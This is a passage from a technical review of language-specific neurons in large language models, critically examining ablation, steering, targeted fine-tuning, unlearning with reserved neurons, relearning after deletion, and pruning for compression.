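Mondal and colleagues also report that zeroing the neurons clearly raised perplexity without a similar decline on the tasks. This is true for XNLI, where zeroing LAPE's neurons lowered scores by at most 1.5 points, but not for XQuAD, where it lowered them by between 9 and 33 points in every language and both models, as the table shows. Zeroing the neurons from Mondal and colleagues' own ranking lowered XQuAD scores by at most 5 points.

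The contrast between the tests comes from the kind of answer each requires. XNLI asks for one of three labels, so a model can lose much of its command of Vietnamese and still choose correctly. XQuAD requires the exact words of an answer, which leaves less room for error.

### Why another study found gains

Gurgurov and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They added the average activations of one language's neurons while Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo were tested on translation, questions about passages, and XNLI. Most scores stayed about the same or improved modestly, by up to 10–20%. Translation and question answering with XQuAD improved most consistently, while XNLI and the Belebele reading test gave mixed results. Raising the activations of the tested language's neurons usually helped, as did raising those of a related language.

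They attribute the difference from Mondal and colleagues' results to their wider range of languages, to adding activations instead of replacing them, and to testing models that hadn't trained on the tasks. The range of languages can't explain why Hindi improved in one study and not in the other. Adding activations is a plausible reason, because it preserves the variation that replacing them removes. But the lack of task training probably matters most, because the models started with very low scores and had more room to improve.

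Guessing among the three XNLI labels would give 33%. Without training on the task, Mistral-Nemo scored between 32.7% and 34.9% in all 15 languages, so it had little ability to strengthen. Llama scored 28.9% in Hindi and 13.0% in Urdu. A score far below guessing usually means that a model isn't giving a valid answer. In the other study, the models had trained on 100,000 English examples and scored between 66.8% and 80.5%. An intervention that only got a model to reply with one of the three labels would raise the low scores a lot and leave the high ones unchanged.

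This would also explain why Hindi and Urdu gained from raising the activations of almost any language's neurons. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest this may be because some neurons encode several concepts. Urdu wasn't one of their 21 languages, so they had no Urdu neurons to raise. Gains that come from almost any set of neurons are more likely to reflect a change in how the model answers than improved ability in Urdu. Ranking the three options by their probabilities would prevent invalid answers.

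The BLEU scores for translation also have problems. Before any intervention, Mistral-Nemo scores 0.176 for Tibetan and 0.144 for Spanish, but it is very unlikely to translate better into Tibetan than into Spanish. It answers only 28.4% of Belebele questions correctly in Tibetan, where guessing would give 25%, compared with 82.3% in Spanish. BLEU depends on how the text is split into words, which may have inflated the Tibetan score.

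Some of the gains in translation probably come from the model switching to the requested language more often. If a model sometimes replies in English when asked for Danish, raising the activations of its Danish neurons should improve its average score, even if its Danish is no better. Counting only the translations that were in Danish both with and without the intervention would separate this effect from any improvement in the Danish itself.

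### Training only the language neurons

Researchers can also train language-specific neurons, rather than override them during a test, and leave most of the model unchanged. Mondal and colleagues did this with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. In the feed-forward blocks, they limited the correction to English neurons, target-language neurons, or both.

Training LAPE's sets of neurons made no useful difference. In Llama, Vietnamese accuracy on XNLI was 80.1% or 80.2%, depending on the set, compared with 80.5% for the model from the earlier test. Hindi and Urdu never rose above their earlier scores either. Training ten random neurons in each layer gave almost the same results, with 80.1% for Vietnamese, 74.8% for Hindi and 69.8% for Urdu.

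This experiment was unlikely to show a benefit, for two reasons. First, in every version, the researchers also trained the attention layers and the part of the model that outputs the label. Those may have learned nearly everything the examples could teach, as the paper suggests. Second, the examples were in English. LAPE selects Vietnamese neurons because they rarely fire on other languages, so they contribute little to the output on English sentences, and training on those sentences probably changes them little.

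Zhao and colleagues report better results from training the neurons that PLND selects. Training on only 400 documents improved performance across their tasks by an average of 3.6% for languages with plenty of training data and 2.3% for languages with little. Their earlier tests covered reading, reasoning, knowledge and summarising, so this evidence is broader than XNLI alone.

The two results are compatible because Zhao and colleagues used documents to strengthen particular languages, while Mondal and colleagues used English examples of a task and hoped the skill would carry over to other languages. Training on more text in a language is an obvious way to improve a model's performance in it, whichever parameters are trained, so the average gains don't establish that these neurons are the right ones to train. That depends on whether training them works better than training an equal number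 of other neurons on the same documents.

English also improved, even though the training included no English text. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that training can strengthen one language without harming others, because the languages use clearly divided sets of parameters. But the improvement fits better with PLND's tendency to select units that several languages share, since training one language's neurons should have left English unchanged if the sets were really separate.

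## Removing a language or a domain from a model

Setting a neuron's output vector dⱼ to zero in the stored weights is an easy way to silence it permanently. This has the same effect on every input as setting its activation to zero during a test. It is much harder to determine whether the model has then permanently lost a capability.

If Chinese has been removed from a model, the model should fail every kind of test in Chinese, keep its other abilities, and not regain Chinese after brief retraining. Ablated models often fail one test of a language and pass another, as Llama-3.1-8B did in Spanish. Few studies retrain the model. Armstrong and colleagues, who report some of the largest losses, silenced neurons only during testing.

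Tests of whether a fact has been removed should include other languages, because a model that no longer states the fact in English may still state it in Turkish. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests 174 combinations of language and script. It counts the languages in which unlearning removes at least 90% of the knowledge, and records how much remains in the language where removal is least complete.

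Any model can learn Chinese from enough Chinese text, so a retraining test needs a baseline, most naturally a similar model that never trained on Chinese. If the pruned model learns Chinese much faster than the baseline, something useful survived the pruning.

### Pruning the neurons for code

An early attempt at removal came from Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*. They tried to delete the ability to write code and keep everything else. For each feed-forward neuron they calculated

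score = average |activation| on code / (average |activation| on general text + ε)

With only two kinds of text, this score ranks neurons in the same order as Armstrong's share score, apart from the effect of ε. This small constant prevents division by zero and also lowers the scores of neurons that barely activate. If ε were 0.01, a neuron averaging 0.30 on code and 0.05 on general text would score 5, while one averaging 0.0030 and 0.0005 would score only 0.29.

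Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores in the damaged model, and repeated this until no neurons were left. Recalculating helps find backup neurons that become active only after others are deleted. This repeated deletion worked slightly better than deleting the same number of neurons in one step.

In OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, ablation that reduced accuracy on code by about 35% reduced accuracy on general text by 5%. When accuracy on code fell by about 80%, accuracy on general text fell by 20%. When perplexity on code rose 64-fold, perplexity on general text doubled (increases in loss of 4.2 and 0.7 nats). The general text still contained a little code, which probably makes the damage to general performance look slightly greater than it was. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general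 text.

The next table shows how many more points of accuracy were lost on code than on general text, at the step where the gap was largest.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons pruned | Attention neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Pythia is the only one of the four models trained without dropout, and the only one in which feed-forward neurons had no advantage. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, although they had expected it to do the opposite by encouraging redundancy. The models also differ in training data and design, so comparing four of them can't show whether dropout is the cause.

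These results fall well short of removal. A loss of 20% on general text is large, and the only test of coding was next-token prediction on existing files. Pochinkov and Schoots acknowledge that the models may have lost the ability to handle the format of code but kept their knowledge of programming. Because retraining large models is expensive, they didn't test whether it would restore the lost ability.

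### Recovery after retraining

Whether retraining can restore a deleted neuron depends on which of its weights were set to zero. Pochinkov and Schoots set both the input and output weights to zero. Retraining can't change these weights, because the gradient for the output weights is proportional to the neuron's activation, which is zero, and the gradient for the input weights passes through the output weights, which are also zero. Any recovery has to come from other neurons. If only the output weights are zero, the neuron still responds to its input, and retraining can reconnect it.

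Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, took small models that had learned to label the names of people, places and organisations in text, deleted the half of their neurons most associated with place names, and then retrained the models. The "neurons" were apparently entries in each layer's output vector rather than feed-forward units. In DistilBERT, the deletion reduced the F1 score for labelling names from 0.937 to 0.034, and two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915.

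The neurons that took over had often responded to something similar before. One had been active on "Bronze" and "Egyptian" in the original model, and after retraining it also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese". In DistilBERT, the highest proportion of place-name neurons shifted from the last of the six layers to the fourth, partly because the deletion removed the most neurons from the layers that had the most place-name neurons.

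Lo and colleagues conclude that models recover deleted concepts quickly, but the DistilBERT scores support this less strongly than they appear to. The original model learned the task in three passes through the same data, so two passes of retraining is not short by comparison. A model that had never learned the task might have done nearly as well after two passes, but Lo and colleagues didn't test one.

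The random control has another problem. DistilGPT2 recovered faster after its place-name neurons were deleted than after the same number of random neurons were deleted, but it had also lost much less. The targeted deletion lowered F1 from 0.434 to 0.385, while the random deletion lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

#### Losing the output before the representation

Fine-tuning better demonstrates that a model can retain a language it has stopped producing. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on English and French, then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before the hundredth step of English-only training. When they reintroduced French at that stage, the model recovered it immediately.

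Later in the English-only training, the model's representations of French deteriorated too. Its vectors for real French sentences became similar to those for the same sentences with their tokens shuffled, and the model relearned French much more slowly. The same sequence appeared with English and Turkish, which have less structure in common than English and French do.

Luo and colleagues studied the causes in models trained on an artificial grammar. The number of steps needed to suppress the output was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the number needed to erase the representation was inversely proportional to its square. With a learning rate ten times smaller, suppression would therefore take ten times as many steps and erasure a hundred times as many. They attribute the difference to suppression following a steady push in one direction, while the representation decays as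 random changes to the weights accumulate. Adding a penalty that kept the weights close to their original values could preserve the representation altogether.

This study didn't silence any neurons, so it doesn't show how fast a model would recover from losing them. But silencing language neurons in the last few layers could similarly stop a model from writing a language while leaving much of its ability to read it. In that case, the model would probably recover quickly.

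### Reserving neurons for removal during training

Researchers can reserve neurons before training instead of searching for separable ones in a finished model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons and one of the 32 attention heads. Text labelled as Spanish could change only these parts and the token embeddings. They switched the reserved parts off for a quarter of the English text so that the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero.

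The resulting model was almost as bad at Spanish as one trained without any Spanish, and its English was slightly worse. The method also worked despite labelling errors. When 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. The model evidently learned most of the unlabelled Spanish in the reserved parts anyway, because those parts already handled Spanish.

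After removing the reserved parts, Shilov and colleagues fitted a correction to the scores of the output tokens before measuring the loss, a step missing from most studies of language neurons. The correction removes most of the rise in NLL that comes from a model merely favouring the words of another language. If a damaged model gave French words a total probability of only 0.01 but still ranked them correctly among themselves, this preference could add as much as 4.6 nats. It would be worth applying the same correction to Mistral 7B, where Armstrong and colleagues found an 8.58-nat rise for Chinese.

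They tested recovery on a different model, which had 254 million parameters and the same number of reserved neurons per layer. They trained it on Wikipedia and then removed biology from it. The table shows how much biology text each model needed during retraining to match one that had learned biology normally.

| How biology was kept out or removed | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a finished model (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
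| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Reserved neurons, set to zero | 350 | 92 million |

The model with reserved neurons took as long to relearn biology as a model that had seen neither biology nor related subjects. Of these experiments, this one came closest to real removal. Training took the equivalent of 5–6% more compute, and the model was slightly worse on other subjects, which may explain its small lead over the model trained without biology articles. The models are tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured only their loss, not whether they could answer questions. They also expect that a user could restore missing knowledge by putting it in the prompt.

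They didn't run the recovery test on Spanish. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) does test recovery of a language, by retraining on about 8 million tokens of Korean. It trains a student model to imitate another model's outputs, and reports that the unlearning holds up against both weak and strong attempts to reverse it.

An earlier method of reserving neurons gave a more modest result in a larger model. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million parameters. After retraining on two virology examples, the model's loss was still 0.182 nats higher than normal on virology (a 20% increase in perplexity) and 0.032 nats higher on general text (a 3% increase). The model was worse at virology but retained much of its knowledge of the subject.

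### What remains when a language's neurons are gone

Removing a model's Chinese neurons might not remove what it learned from Chinese text. If languages share the middle layers, a fact that appeared only in the Chinese training text might be stored there, and the model could still state it in English. Removing a language would then not delete the private or dangerous information learned from it.

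None of the ablation studies discussed here tests this. Le and Li found that silencing LAPE's Chinese neurons left the English score on MMLU unchanged, but MMLU covers subjects that are thoroughly documented in English text. The Belebele reading test provides the passage needed to answer each question, so it is a weak test of stored facts.

Luo and colleagues found that after their model had stopped writing French, it could still use a French passage to predict the English text that followed. This ability declined much more slowly than its ability to write French. This suggests that the model could still draw information from French, though the result concerns text in the prompt rather than facts learned in training.

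Even in an intact model, facts learned in one language don't always transfer fully to others. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemma2-9B, after learning a set of facts in English, scored 97 on them in English, 86 in German, 47 in Russian and 12 in a language labelled "CH", presumably Chinese. Transfer was stronger between languages that share a script or family. Facts learned by brief fine-tuning may transfer less than those repeated throughout pretraining, but the gap between German and Chinese is hard to reconcile with a single store of facts that is equally accessible from every language.

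Researchers could test directly whether removing a language from a model also removes the knowledge it learned in that language. They would teach the model invented facts in Chinese and keep only those it could also state in English. They would then silence its Chinese neurons, including those shared with Japanese, and ask for the facts in English again. A second set of facts, taught in English, would show how much of any loss came from general damage. If the model recalled the Chinese-taught facts as well as the English-taught ones, removing the language would not have removed the knowledge.

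Reserving neurons might give a different result, because it prevents labelled Spanish text from changing the shared layers. Facts that occur only in that text should mostly disappear when the reserved neurons are removed. Shilov and colleagues couldn't have seen this in their bilingual model, because the Spanish stories it was trained on were translations of the English ones.

### Compression

Knowing which neurons matter for only one language might also help developers make models smaller. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing its weights with less precision, and a developer might want to protect some neurons from it. In the common 4-bit format, each weight takes one of 16 values, and a block of 128 weights shares a scale. Armstrong and colleagues tried to quantise only blocks free of language and code neurons, but found no such block in any of their three models. Their selective quantisation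 therefore left every weight unchanged, and the NLL stayed the same to four decimal places.

This depends on how many neurons count as selective. The calculation assumes 12–21%, far more than the 0.65–1.14% that passed the paper's threshold for a strong preference. If 12% of neurons are selective and scattered at random, the chance that a block of 128 contains none is less than one in ten million. With the stricter threshold, 23–43% of blocks would contain none.

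The mixing is also easy to undo. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the output if all three weight matrices are reordered to match. A layer of Mistral 7B has 14,336 neurons, or 112 blocks. Even if 21% of the neurons were selective, they would fit into 24 blocks, leaving 88 with none. Armstrong and colleagues mention reordering as a possible next step, along with choosing the precision neuron by neuron. But there may be little to gain, because quantising every block raised NLL by only 0.028 to 0.081 nats, and the increase was not consistently larger for any one language.

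Pruning saves memory by deleting neurons. Zhou and colleagues used their importance scores to decide which neurons to keep in six mixture-of-experts models. One version of the method balanced the scores across domains. The models kept 91% to 98% of their original performance on average with 75% of their neurons. Keeping half of the neurons reduced memory use by 36% to 43% and let the models process batches of prompts 17% to 39% faster.

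This kind of pruning has almost the opposite aim from removing a domain. The invented importance scores below show the difference.

| Neuron | Code | Chinese | Medicine | To compress the model | To remove Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | keep | keep |
| H | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | keep | delete |
| I | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | delete | makes little difference |

Successfully compressing a model is not evidence that a domain can be removed from it. Compression works if the model has enough neurons like I, which matter little to any domain. Removal requires neurons like H, and the model must also be unable to process Chinese with neurons like G alone.

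The average can also hide the loss of a domain. In one comparison, Zhou and colleagues averaged over eleven tasks. A pruned model that failed one task completely and kept its full performance on the other ten would still retain 91% of its performance on average.
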